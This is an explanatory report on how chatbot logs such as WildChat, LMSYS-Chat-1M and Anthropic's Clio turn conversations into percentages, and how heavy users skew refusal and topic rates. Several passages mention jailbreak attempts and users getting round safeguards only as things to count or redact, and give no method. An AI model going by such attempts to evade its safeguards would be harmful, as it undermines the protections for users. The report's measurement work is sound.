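# Heavy users, scripted traffic and jailbreak attempts in logged chatbot conversations

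## What chatbot logs record and how they become statistics

A chatbot log is a record of the messages between people and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that run chatbots keep logs of their own services. A few research groups have built public logs by offering people free access to a model in return for permission to publish what they typed. Researchers use both kinds to study what people ask for in everyday use, how often the model declines, and which values its answers express. They usually report the results as percentages of conversations.

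Suppose a log holds 10,000 conversations and the model refuses something in 400 of them, a refusal rate of 4%. Suppose also that 300 of those 400 came from three people, who each sent the same forbidden request about a hundred times with small changes of wording. The 4% is correct for the log, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user is refused. Without those 300 conversations, the rate is 100 in 9,700, or about 1%. Whether a researcher can notice this depends on what the log records about users.

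### What one entry holds

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest public chatbot logs, with about a million ChatGPT conversations. Each comes with its text, the time, the model, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address, which is a code made by putting the network address through a scrambling function. The same address always yields the same code, so a researcher can group everything that came from one address without learning what the address was. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *WildVis*, a search tool in which clicking a code lists every conversation from that address. They used it to recover all 15 conversations of one user whom an earlier study of journalists had examined.

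In this report, a conversation is one thread of messages between a user and a chatbot. A turn is one user message and the model's answer. A user is whoever sends messages under one identifier, which may be an address or an account. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns; about 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

The conversations in a chatbot log are sometimes reconstructed from separate records. WildChat's servers stored each turn separately, along with the history before it, and Zhao and colleagues joined 2,713,695 turns into conversations by matching the history, IP address and browser details. They had to loosen the IP address match because some people's addresses changed mid-conversation, which is also a reason not to treat each address as one person.

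A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Neither WildChat nor the other large public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a field that marks refusals. Researchers have to write a rule for spotting them or have a model read the answers, and the refusal rate depends partly on the method they choose.

Jailbreak attempts are even harder to count. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt meant to make a model produce what it is trained to refuse, and logs don't record users' intent, so researchers count something else. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's moderation filter, an automatic classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and similar text. They called a conversation an attempt if the filter flagged any user message in it, and a success if the filter flagged any of the model's answers. This rule can count a plain request for a sex scene as an attempt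 even when the model has no safety training to get around, and it misses jailbreak prompts that use innocuous wording. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online, and counted the seven most prominent ones in their log. This method misses prompts that users wrote themselves.

### The public logs

To collect WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the publication of their chats before they could type. Collection for the first full edition ran from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, an average of about five per address. GPT-3.5 answered roughly three quarters of the conversations.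 The GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023, when the budget ran short, so the mix of models shifts from month to month.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns on its project page that a service on Hugging Face mostly attracts developers and people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may encourage conversations that users would avoid on a site with registration. Anonymity is directly relevant to refusals because the requests people prefer to make anonymously are often the ones a model declines.

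The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a free website where Zheng and colleagues offered 25 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and their own open model, Vicuna. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two of their choice side by side, or compare two anonymous models in Chatbot Arena, which fed a public leaderboard. This site also required no registration. The dataset contains one million conversations from April to August 2023, from 210,479 users, again counted by IP address. Almost half of the conversations, 490,712, were with Vicuna-13B; Vicuna was the site's default. An average over the whole dataset therefore largely reflects one small open model from 2023.

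*LMSYS-Chat-1M* lists the fields of each released entry: a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the moderation filter's output. There is no user identifier or timestamp. An outsider can compute what share of the conversations contain a refusal, but cannot directly count the users behind them. Zheng and colleagues could count IP addresses, but everyone who has since worked from the released fields has had to treat the million conversations as separate events. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which draws on the 777,453 conversations tagged as English, describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. That description fits much of the site's traffic, so the percentages may not apply to a chatbot that people use for their work.

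Both logs are also old. LMSYS-Chat-1M stops in August 2023 and the first full edition of WildChat in the spring of 2024. A later edition with 4.8 million conversations, WildChat-4.8M, runs into 2025. No public log on this scale covers the models of 2026. The date matters because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns in WildChat conversations from April and May 2023. After June, the chatbot's share dropped sharply, to below the users' share. They attribute the drop mainly to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June. A refusal rate calculated over the whole period would average the behaviour of two rather different systems.

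### From private conversations to percentages

Company logs identify users more reliably than network addresses do, because an account stays the same when the address changes. The logs also contain private information, so companies publish summaries and withhold the text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step a system for producing such summaries, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude. The paper cites earlier studies of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 10,000 with ChatGPT; its own main sample was a million conversations.

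Clio starts from a random sample. For the general picture of what people do on Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, on the Free and Pro plans only. They left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface other programs use to call the model. This removes one obvious source of automated traffic, though a script can also run through an ordinary consumer account. They sampled conversations rather than users, and each conversation had the same chance of selection. For some other analyses, they sampled the model's answers and then kept one per conversation, which gives long conversations more weight.

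A model then reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted overall. Anthropic calls the attribute recorded this way a facet. It may be a sentence, a category like the language of the chat, a score from 1 to 5, or a count of turns. If the facet is a sentence, software converts it into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into groups called clusters, and a large run yields thousands of them. A second model reads a sample of sentences from each cluster and another from just outside it, then writes a name and short description for the cluster. Further steps group the clusters into broader categories. The published percentage is the share of conversations in a category. An analyst can also colour the map of clusters by other facets, and Tamkin and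 colleagues give the fraction of refusals as an example.

Before anyone sees the result, Clio discards small clusters, keeping only those that exceed both a minimum number of distinct accounts and a minimum number of conversations. The paper gives neither minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how an attacker might extract private information from the system, uses fewer than 50 chats as its example of a cluster too small to keep, but that figure is an illustration and does not come from Anthropic.

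The minimum number of accounts per cluster protects privacy but treats heavy users inconsistently. If one person's thousand near-identical requests form their own cluster, the cluster is dropped. If they resemble what other people ask, they join a larger cluster and all thousand count. A cluster with 200 accounts passes any minimum of 200 or less, even if one account supplied three quarters of its conversations, because the rule doesn't limit how much each account contributes. A script that runs through many accounts also passes. Anthropic turns the minimums off in its safety work because its staff are looking for coordinated abuse.

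Tamkin and colleagues tested the labelling on artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations in the right broad category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, and the researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material. Labels are therefore less reliable on the topics where refusals are likely to be most common.

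### The practice in 2026

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and, in the spring of 2026, let outside researchers use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pilot. A Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai and METR's came from the programming tool Claude Code. All three covered only consumer plans. The researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers then received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but did not see any conversations or accounts.

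Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows that Anthropic still enforces the minimums and still has not published them. It drops clusters that fall short or merges them with others, so a released cluster sometimes combines unrelated activities. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

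According to the appendix, Insights clusters only open-ended answers and tallies the answers to questions with fixed options. A yes-or-no question about whether Claude refused would produce two very large categories, both far above any plausible minimum, and the tally would include every conversation of every heavy user. The privacy rule therefore does not prevent the distortion in the example of the three users.

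Anthropic advises against reading cluster sizes as measurements and recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the descriptions tend to overstate problems, partly because the model is instructed to prefer names that state harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic also says that its published accuracy figures concern the topic of a conversation, and that the original paper did not validate questions asking Claude to judge the model's behaviour. The 94% figure therefore does not show that Claude identifies refusals accurately, because refusal is a behaviour rather than a topic.

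Before handing over results, Anthropic's staff redacted or removed clusters that described how users got round its safeguards, so the released data also lack some relevant material. These clusters made up 1.9% of all clusters in the Stanford study and held 4.28% of its conversations. In the other two studies, they held 3.85% and 2.96% of conversations. According to the appendix, planting conversations to make a topic look larger than it is would be impractical, because an attacker would know neither the sampling dates nor the questions. This reasoning is sound for deliberate manipulation, but it does not cover a user who has never heard of the study and repeats a request hundreds of times for private reasons.

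### The conversation as the unit

Nearly all published figures from these systems count conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development makes up over 10% of conversations on Claude.ai. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude for work, Anthropic (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks make up 24% of sampled conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a newer data collection that samples conversations every day. The company's study of the values Claude expresses, which a later section examines, is also based on conversations.

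Written summaries can easily turn a statistic about conversations into a claim about people. In its summary of the Stanford study, Anthropic says that people bring high-stakes work to AI more than expected, and supports this with the finding that over half of conversations involved handing over a consequential task. That finding would hold if most users did this occasionally, or if a busy minority did it all day and the rest hardly ever. The released percentages can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

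The main exceptions count turns, which gives long conversations even more weight. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report that 10.46% of user turns in WildChat were flagged as toxic by at least one of their two classifiers. The choice between counting turns and counting conversations changes the figure even within a single log. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found 54,427 conversations with at least one flagged message, or 5.4%. When Zhao and colleagues applied OpenAI's filter to a random sample of 1,000 examples from the same log, it flagged 3.08% of user turns and 4.12% of the models' turns. The sample is small and the version of the filter may have differed, but one would expect a lower rate for turns, since a single flagged message is enough to mark a whole conversation.

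## Why a rate per conversation gives heavy users more weight

Counting conversations instead of users gives more weight to people who start many conversations, just as counting turns gives more weight to long conversations. A heavy user contributes far more conversations than the typical user in the same log, perhaps several hundred where others have two or three. An invented log with round numbers shows how such users affect a refusal rate.

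### Two averages from one log

The log has 1,000 users. Most of them had two conversations, and the model refused something in 1% of those. Twenty users had 400 conversations each, and the model refused something in 10% of theirs.

| | Users | Conversations each | Total conversations | Refusal rate | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 980 | 2 | 1,960 | 1% | 19.6 |
| Heavy users | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |
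| Whole log | 1,000 | 9.96 on average | 9,960 | | 819.6 |

The per-conversation rate is the share of all conversations that contain a refusal. Here it is 819.6 divided by 9,960, or 8.23%. The per-user rate is the average of the users' own shares, with each user counting equally. With 980 users at 1% and 20 at 10%, it is 1.18%. Both rates are correct, though the first is about seven times the second. The heavy users are 2% of the people but have 80% of the conversations, so they largely determine the per-conversation rate and have little effect on the per-user rate.

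A short formula gives the gap for any log. Let n be the number of conversations a user holds, let r be the share of them in which the model refuses, and let E[ ] mean the average over all users. Multiplying n by r gives one user's refused conversations. Summing these over all users and dividing by the sum of n gives the per-conversation rate. Dividing both sums by the number of users turns them into averages without changing the result:

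per-conversation rate = E[nr] / E[n]

per-user rate = E[r]

The covariance of n and r measures whether the two tend to rise together, and its definition is Cov(n, r) = E[nr] − E[n]E[r]. Dividing both sides by E[n] gives the difference between the two rates:

E[nr] / E[n] − E[r] = Cov(n, r) / E[n]

In the invented log, E[nr] is 0.8196, E[n] is 9.96 and E[r] is 0.0118, so the covariance is 0.702. Dividing the covariance by E[n] gives 0.0705, which is the gap of 7.05 percentage points between 8.23% and 1.18%.

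Because E[n] is positive, the gap has the same sign as the covariance. Heavy users raise the per-conversation rate above the per-user rate only if their conversations have the feature more often than other users' do, and they pull it below if theirs have it less often. Suppose the same 20 people use the chatbot for a harmless task, such as translating product descriptions, and the model never refuses them. The log then contains 19.6 refusals in 9,960 conversations, a per-conversation rate of 0.20%, while the per-user rate is 0.98%. The per-conversation rate is now about a fifth of the refusal rate most users experience, although use is just as concentrated as before.

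A researcher therefore can't tell from concentration alone which way a statistic leans. The formula works for any feature that a conversation either has or lacks, including the expression of a boundary-related value, which is one a model expresses when it sets a limit on what it will do. Each user has one n but a different r for each feature, so the same heavy users can raise one percentage and lower another. If every conversation belongs to exactly one category, heavy users who raise or lower one category's share must move at least one other in the opposite direction, because the gaps across the categories add up to zero. For example, twenty people who translate all day increase the share of translation and reduce the combined share of everything else, including refused requests.

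The gap also equals the correlation between n and r, times the standard deviation of r, times the coefficient of variation of n (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In the invented log these are 1, 1.26 percentage points and 5.59, and their product is again 7.05 points. If any of the three is near zero, the two averages nearly agree. Very uneven usage therefore creates little gap when heavy users resemble everyone else on the feature being measured.

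### Size-biased sampling

Statisticians studied this effect in other settings long before chatbot logs existed. In spring 1974, the State University of New York at Stony Brook taught 737 classes with an average of 40.5 students. In *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, Feld and Grofman (1977) calculated that students experienced an average class size of 147. Teachers and students can therefore report different averages from their own experience and both be right. A random sample of classes will average about 40 students, but a random sample of students will report much larger classes on average, because most students are in large lecture courses.

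If s is the size of a class, the average class size that students experience is Σs²/Σs, where Σ means the sum over all classes. Feld and Grofman show that this equals the ordinary average multiplied by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). At Stony Brook, the standard deviation was 65.8 and the factor was about 3.6. In the music department, which offered 30 courses, the factor was 12, because the average course had 55 students while the average student was in a course of 659.

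In a chatbot log, users correspond to classes and conversations correspond to students. The average user in the invented log holds about 10 conversations, but the average conversation comes from a user who holds 322. The second average is 32 times the first, a much larger ratio than in the music department.

Feld and Grofman also give a real example of large units lowering a rate. Average attendance across classes was 62%, but only 52% of registered students were attending, because large classes had worse attendance than small ones. They predicted that making classes similar in size would raise attendance by about a fifth, but noted that this assumes class size is the cause. The covariance formula doesn't require that assumption, but it doesn't support causal claims either. Even if heavy users of a chatbot get more refusals, capping their use might not make the model refuse any of them less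 often.

This effect is called size-biased sampling. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, defines it with a formula that applies directly here. If p(n) is the share of users who hold n conversations, those users account for n × p(n) / E[n] of all conversations. In the invented log, heavy users account for 400 × 0.02 / 9.96, or 80%, of conversations.

Rao gives the example of two surveys of tourists in Morocco in 1966. The 3,000 tourists interviewed in hotels reported an average stay of 17.8 days, while the 12,321 interviewed at the border as they left reported an average of 9.0. Officials distrusted the hotel figure and discarded it. Rao argues that the hotel answers were true but over-represented long stays, because a tourist who stays for 30 days is available to a hotel interviewer on ten times as many days as one who stays for three. He shows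 that the harmonic mean of the hotel answers, which weights each answer in inverse proportion to the length of stay, would have been a valid estimate of the average stay.

The same correction works on a log if each conversation is weighted by one divided by the number of conversations its user has. This turns the per-conversation rate into the per-user rate, but it requires a user identifier, which LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks.

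In another of Rao's examples, the feature being measured affects who gets into the sample. While lecturing in cities from Bangalore to Lima, he asked students about their brothers and sisters. In the families of 1,206 male students, 60% of the children were boys. Each son gives a family another chance of being in this sample, and a family with only daughters can't be in it at all. When Rao subtracted the students themselves, the share of boys fell to 50.3%. A log can contain a similar link if people respond to a refusal by opening a new conversation and trying again, because a high r then increases n.

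Averaging over users does not always remove the size bias, because heavy users are also more likely to appear in a sample. Suppose a researcher draws 1% of the conversations in the invented log at random and averages over the users who appear. A user with two conversations appears with probability 1 − 0.99², about 2%, while a user with 400 appears with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, about 98%. (Rao gives the same formula for the chance that an observer spots a herd of a given size.) The sample then contains about 20 light users and 20 heavy ones, and the per-user rate is about 5.5% instead of 1.18%.

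A short collection period has a similar effect. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) examines the problem in online experiments that compare two versions of a product over some days. Light users are less likely to show up during the experiment, so the people in the data use the product more, on average, than the whole population does. Both effects would apply to Clio's sample of conversations from eight days of traffic, even if someone with access to the account numbers averaged it over accounts.

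### The effective number of users

Heavy users also make a rate less precise, even when they resemble everyone else and the two averages agree. Leslie Kish gave a standard way to measure this loss of precision in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* and restated it in *Survey Statistician* No. 17, the newsletter of the International Association of Survey Statisticians. When observations have unequal weights k, the variance of their average grows by the factor m × Σk² / (Σk)², where m is the number of observations. Dividing m by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be just as precise.

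A per-conversation rate is a weighted average of users' own rates, with the number of conversations as the weight. The effective number of users is therefore

(Σn)² / Σn²

For the invented log, this is 9,960² divided by 3,203,920, or about 31. The log has 1,000 users, but its per-conversation rate is about as precise as an average over 31 equally active users. Kish's factor is the same ratio that Feld and Grofman found for classes, so the 30 music courses at Stony Brook have an effective number of 2.5.

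How much this matters depends on how much the heavy users differ from each other. If the model refuses each of the 20 heavy users exactly 10% of the time, removing one of them lowers the per-conversation rate only from 8.23% to 8.15%. The group average and the overall rate are the same if the model always refuses two of them and never refuses the other 18, but removing one of those two lowers the overall rate to 4.39%. That drop of almost four percentage points is far larger than the standard margin of error, which is plus or minus 0.54 points when the 9,960 conversations are treated as independent.

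Between these extremes, the loss of precision depends on how alike each user's conversations are. Kish measures this likeness with a correlation, roh, and for groups of equal size b the variance is multiplied by 1 + roh × (b − 1). He warns that the formula works less well when group sizes are very unequal, as they are in a chatbot log. The same algebra applies if b is replaced by the size-weighted average group size, which is 322 in the invented log. With a correlation of zero, all 9,960 conversations count as independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 17, so the log is only as precise as about 585 independent conversations. With a correlation of 1, where each user's conversations all turn out the same way, that number falls to 31, the effective number of users.

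A larger log therefore doesn't necessarily give a more precise rate. Suppose the invented log grows a hundredfold, to 996,000 conversations. If a hundred times as many people use the chatbot, with the same mix of heavy and light users, the effective number of users rises to about 3,100. If the same 1,000 people each hold a hundred times as many conversations, it stays at 31, because multiplying every n by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone who knows only the total can't tell which of these happened.

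The figure of 31 is a rough guide, because chatbot logs can violate the assumptions behind Kish's formula. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that the formula treats the variance of the observations as roughly constant, and that it is a good approximation only when the weights have little to do with the outcome. They studied weights that correct surveys for people who didn't respond, and in their simulations an estimate with more uneven weights sometimes had the smaller variance. In the invented log, weight and outcome are strongly related, since every heavy user has the higher rate. The effective number is best used as a warning that a few people may be determining the result. A margin of error has to be calculated from the users' own rates.

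It also measures only how unevenly the people in a log contribute, and those people may differ from the people a researcher wants to describe. Even if everyone used a free chatbot on a site for developers equally often, its log could still represent the general public poorly. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows how severe this problem can be with an example from the 2016 US presidential election, in which accounting for data quality makes a very large dataset no more informative than a simple random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

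### Which average fits which question

Medical researchers face the same choice between averages when a trial assigns whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a treatment that improves the outcome by 5 points in three small hospitals with 10 patients each, and by 1 point in three large hospitals with 100 patients each. The average improvement is 1.4 points per patient and 3 per hospital. They argue that researchers should decide which average they want before choosing a method of analysis. If the aim is to reduce deaths, the average per patient matters most because it represents the effect on the population. If the aim is to make doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics, the average per doctor may matter too, because it describes prescribing habits.

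Kahan and colleagues also warn against leaving the choice to statistical software. Two common methods, mixed-effects models and one form of generalized estimating equations, weight groups partly by how similar their members are. When outcomes depend on group size, the result can differ from both averages. Fitting such a model to a chatbot log, with users as the groups, may therefore give a refusal rate that matches neither the per-conversation rate nor the per-user rate.

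People may use refusal statistics to learn what the model's traffic contains, what a typical user experiences, or how the model tends to answer a given request.

The per-conversation rate, with heavy users included, is the right figure for describing the content of traffic. In the invented log, a company that has to review refused conversations needs staff for 820 of them, not for the 118 that a rate of 1.18% would suggest. If the model gives dangerous instructions 800 times, the instructions are equally dangerous whether 20 people or 800 received them. A researcher who removes heavy users from such a count as unrepresentative removes most of the conversations being counted. When a log is complete, its per-conversation rate describes that period without sampling error, however few users it has. The effective number of users matters when someone uses the rate to predict next month's traffic,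 which could change sharply if a few people left.

However, "the model refuses 8% of conversations" would be wrong as a claim about any user in the invented log, because the rate is 1% for 980 users and 10% for the other 20.

The per-user rate is much closer than the per-conversation rate to a typical user's experience, though "typical" can mean more than one thing. In the invented log, the mean per-user refusal rate is 1.18% and the median is 1%. If refusals occur independently, about 2% of light users and nearly all heavy users will get at least one, or about 4% of all users. A company worried about first impressions might care most about that share. All of these figures depend on identifying users correctly. If 200 light users in an office share one network address, they appear in a public log as a single heavy user.

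Neither average measures how the model tends to answer a given request, because both also depend on what people ask. Suppose the model in the invented log refuses only one kind of request, and does so half the time. If light users make that request in 2% of their conversations and heavy users in 20%, the refusal rates are 1% and 10%. A stricter model that always refuses that request would have the same rates if light users made it in 1% of their conversations and heavy users in 10%. The stricter model refuses the request twice as often, but the per-conversation and per-user averages are the same in both logs.

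The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Kahan and colleagues' example, the two averages differ because the treatment works better in small hospitals. If its benefit were the same everywhere, both averages would equal that benefit, even if patients in large hospitals were sicker before treatment. Likewise, if a new model refuses every user one percentage point less often than the old one, both averages fall by one point, provided the same people keep using it in the same way. Unlike a trial, ordinary chatbot use does not create comparable groups by random assignment. If the 20 heavy users leave on the day a company introduces a new model, the per-conversation rate falls from 8.23% to 1% even if the new model behaves the same as the old one.

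A researcher who wants to learn how a model answers a request has to hold the request fixed, by comparing conversations that contain it or by sending it to the model many times. A heavy user sometimes does this unintentionally. If one person sends the same request in 400 separate conversations and the model refuses 40 of them, the refusal rate for that request, with that model and wording, is 10%, with a margin of error of about three points. Those 400 conversations are good evidence about one request, but they distort an average meant to describe a thousand people. If the user starts rewording the request after each refusal, the conversations are no longer a clean measurement because the later ones test different prompts.

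## How unevenly conversations are spread over users

In the invented log, each user had either 2 or 400 conversations. Real logs have users at every level in between, and some with far more than 400. How much a few people can shift a percentage depends on how quickly the number of users falls as conversations per user increase.

### Power laws and other uneven distributions

Researchers often describe very uneven distributions as power laws. The number of conversations per user, n, follows a power law if the probability of n is proportional to n^(−α), where the constant α is called the exponent. If α is 2, people with 20 conversations are a quarter as common as people with 10, and people with 2,000 are a quarter as common as people with 1,000. Because this ratio stays the same however large n gets, a large log is likely to contain a few users with enormous numbers of conversations. In practice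 a power law usually holds only above some minimum n, so researchers speak of a power-law tail.

If the law holds over the whole range and α is above 2, the most active fraction P of users accounts for a share P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of all conversations. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that the 80/20 rule, under which 20% of people hold 80% of something, corresponds to an α of about 2.16. With an α of about 2.06, the most active 2% of users would account for 80% of conversations.

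The top 2% also hold 80% in the invented log, which has only two values of n and is nothing like a power law, so uneven use is not evidence of a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives an example of real data that are very uneven without following one: the email address books of 16,881 users of a large university computer system. The number of entries per book ranged over about three orders of magnitude, but a different curve, the stretched exponential, seemed to describe the distribution.

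*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a way to test for a power law. A common shortcut is to plot the frequency of each value on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line, and to read the exponent from the slope. In the paper's test of this shortcut on 10,000 whole numbers generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, the fitted line gave about 1.5. A line that looks straight is also weak evidence of a power law, because samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve) all looked roughly straight.

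Their own procedure begins by estimating the minimum, n_min, and the exponent. The best exponent is the one that makes the observed values most probable. For whole numbers it is close to

α = 1 + m / Σ ln(n / (n_min − ½))

where m is the number of users with at least n_min conversations and the sum runs over those users. The analyst then generates a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted law, fits a power law to each, and measures how far each one lies from its own fit. If 10% or fewer of them fit worse than the real data do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. If it survives, the analyst still has to compare it with rivals such as the log-normal, which may fit as well or better. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that people had thought followed power laws, and ruled the law out for some of them.

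A researcher who has user identifiers can count the heavy users' share directly, which is usually safer than fitting a curve. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities calculated from an assumed law may fit the data much worse than a direct check of the law would suggest. The shape of the distribution matters more when someone extrapolates to a larger log. The effective number of users grows in proportion to the population only if the mix of heavy and light users stays the same. Under a power law the mix changes, because a larger population includes more extreme users. With an exponent of 2.5, a hundred times as many users gives only about 22 times the effective number.

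Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) counted the days on which each person used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They describe the distribution of these counts as a power law with an exponential cutoff, which multiplies the power law by e^(−λn), where n is now the number of days. This factor has little effect when n is small, but it eventually shrinks faster than any power of n, so very high counts are much rarer than under a pure power law.

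No Copilot user could be active on more than 183 days, the length of the period, but the number of conversations had no such limit. Users who were active on more days also held more conversations per day, so conversations are probably spread more unevenly over users than active days are.

### Long conversations and unstable averages

A tail without a cutoff can make an ordinary average unreliable. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Chai, an app on which people chat with bots designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Of 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. As an illustration and not a tested fit, the researchers drew a power law with a slope of −1.8 (an exponent of 1.8) beside the data,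 and it matched the tail well.

A pure power law with an exponent of 1.8 has no finite mean or variance. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the mean is finite only if the exponent α is above 2, and the variance only if α is above 3. The largest values cause this. Among m conversations, the length of the longest typically grows in proportion to m^(1/(α−1)), which is m^1.25 when α is 1.8. Calculating the average divides this length by m, so the longest conversation's contribution to the average grows as m^0.25. With ten times as many conversations, that contribution is about 1.8 times as large, so the average keeps rising as conversations are added.

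Conversation length has a true average because every real conversation is finite, but a few very long conversations can dominate it. On Chai, the 0.1% of conversations with more than 5,000 messages added at least 5 messages to the average, and the 1.1% with between 500 and 5,000 added at least 5.5. Together they added at least 10.5 messages, which is more than the length of a typical conversation.

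The published percentages fall from 1.2% to 0.1% as conversation length rises tenfold, which implies an exponent of about 2.1, or between 1.9 and 2.4 allowing for rounding. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 2, so these percentages don't settle whether it is. If the exponent is between 2 and 3, the sample mean does converge, though slowly, and the usual margin of error fails because it requires a finite variance. Irvine and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute the unstable average to the undefined variance. They dealt with the instability by averaging only conversations of at most 100 messages. They also found a spike at exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for people who did not pay, so the company's pricing affected the distribution too.

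A refusal rate always lies between 0 and 1, because each conversation counts as either 0 or 1. But if the number of conversations per user has a very long tail, the weighting of users becomes unstable, and the rate depends heavily on which few people happen to be the most active and on what they ask for.

The Chai data give the length of conversations but not the number per user. In a per-conversation rate, someone who exchanges 5,000 messages with a bot in one thread counts once, while someone who opens 2,500 single-turn conversations counts 2,500 times.

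### A few hundred people and a third of the log

WildChat offers much more direct evidence about conversations per user. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first full edition included requests for fiction, and that a small group of users had made most of those requests.

The researchers first used a word list to exclude conversations that were probably not fiction. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify whether the user had asked for fiction, based on the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation. The instructions defined fiction as content that is imaginative, speculative or not grounded in real-world facts, so the category includes role-play, fan fiction and erotica as well as original stories.

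To check the labels, all three researchers read 300 randomly chosen conversations. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). By their consensus, 97% of the conversations the model labelled as fiction were fiction, and the model found 94% of all the fiction in the sample. It found only 69% of the sexually explicit material. A search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned almost the same total, 35%, but the two methods overlapped by only about half. The word search missed many requests for fiction and picked up unrelated conversations, such as requests for computer scripts.

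The model labelled 195,271 conversations as fiction. Of these, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, and some were both. The dataset's own moderation labels flag 35% of the fiction conversations, compared with about 7% of the others.

Two percent of the users who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that there were 10,082 users. That figure appears to cover only the fiction conversations, since the first full edition of WildChat has 204,736 addresses. If so, the 2% would be about 200 people with more than 156,000 conversations, an average of over 770 each and more than a quarter of all the English conversations in the log.

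Keeping only one conversation per user reduced the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The heaviest users are much more likely to ask for fiction, so the 34% figure overstates the typical user's interest almost fivefold.

The lower figure is also somewhat less certain than the check on the labels suggests. The 300 test conversations were a random sample of conversations, so heavy users probably supplied many of them, and the check is a weaker test of how well the model labels other users' conversations. False positives also make up a larger share of the conversations labeled as fiction when fiction is rare. If the model's error rates are the same for all users, the true share of fiction with one conversation per user is about 6%.

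### Repeated stories

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often people repeated themselves. They grouped the opening prompts of fiction conversations by meaning, putting only near-duplicates together. A user's repetition rate is 1 minus the ratio of groups to fiction conversations, so someone with ten fiction conversations whose prompts fall into four groups has a rate of 60%.

The average rate was 42% among the 4,413 estimated users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the most active 2% of them (88 users), and 85% among the ten most prolific users. These 88 are fewer than the 2% behind most of the fiction, because that earlier percentage also counts users with only one fiction conversation.

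Part of this increase comes from the formula. A user with two identical prompts gets a rate of 50%, the highest possible for two conversations, while a user with a thousand identical prompts gets 99.9%. The figures still show that heavy users repeated themselves a great deal, but not how much more likely they were than other users to repeat a prompt.

The most prolific user spent several months on a fan story about a character who unexpectedly goes into labour, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. This person started the same or nearly the same story thousands of times. The prompt was often a long stretch of dialogue that broke off mid-sentence, and the model ended it slightly differently each time. Another user had more than 900 conversations on various topics over eleven months, but kept returning to the same time-travel plot, once thirteen times in a row.

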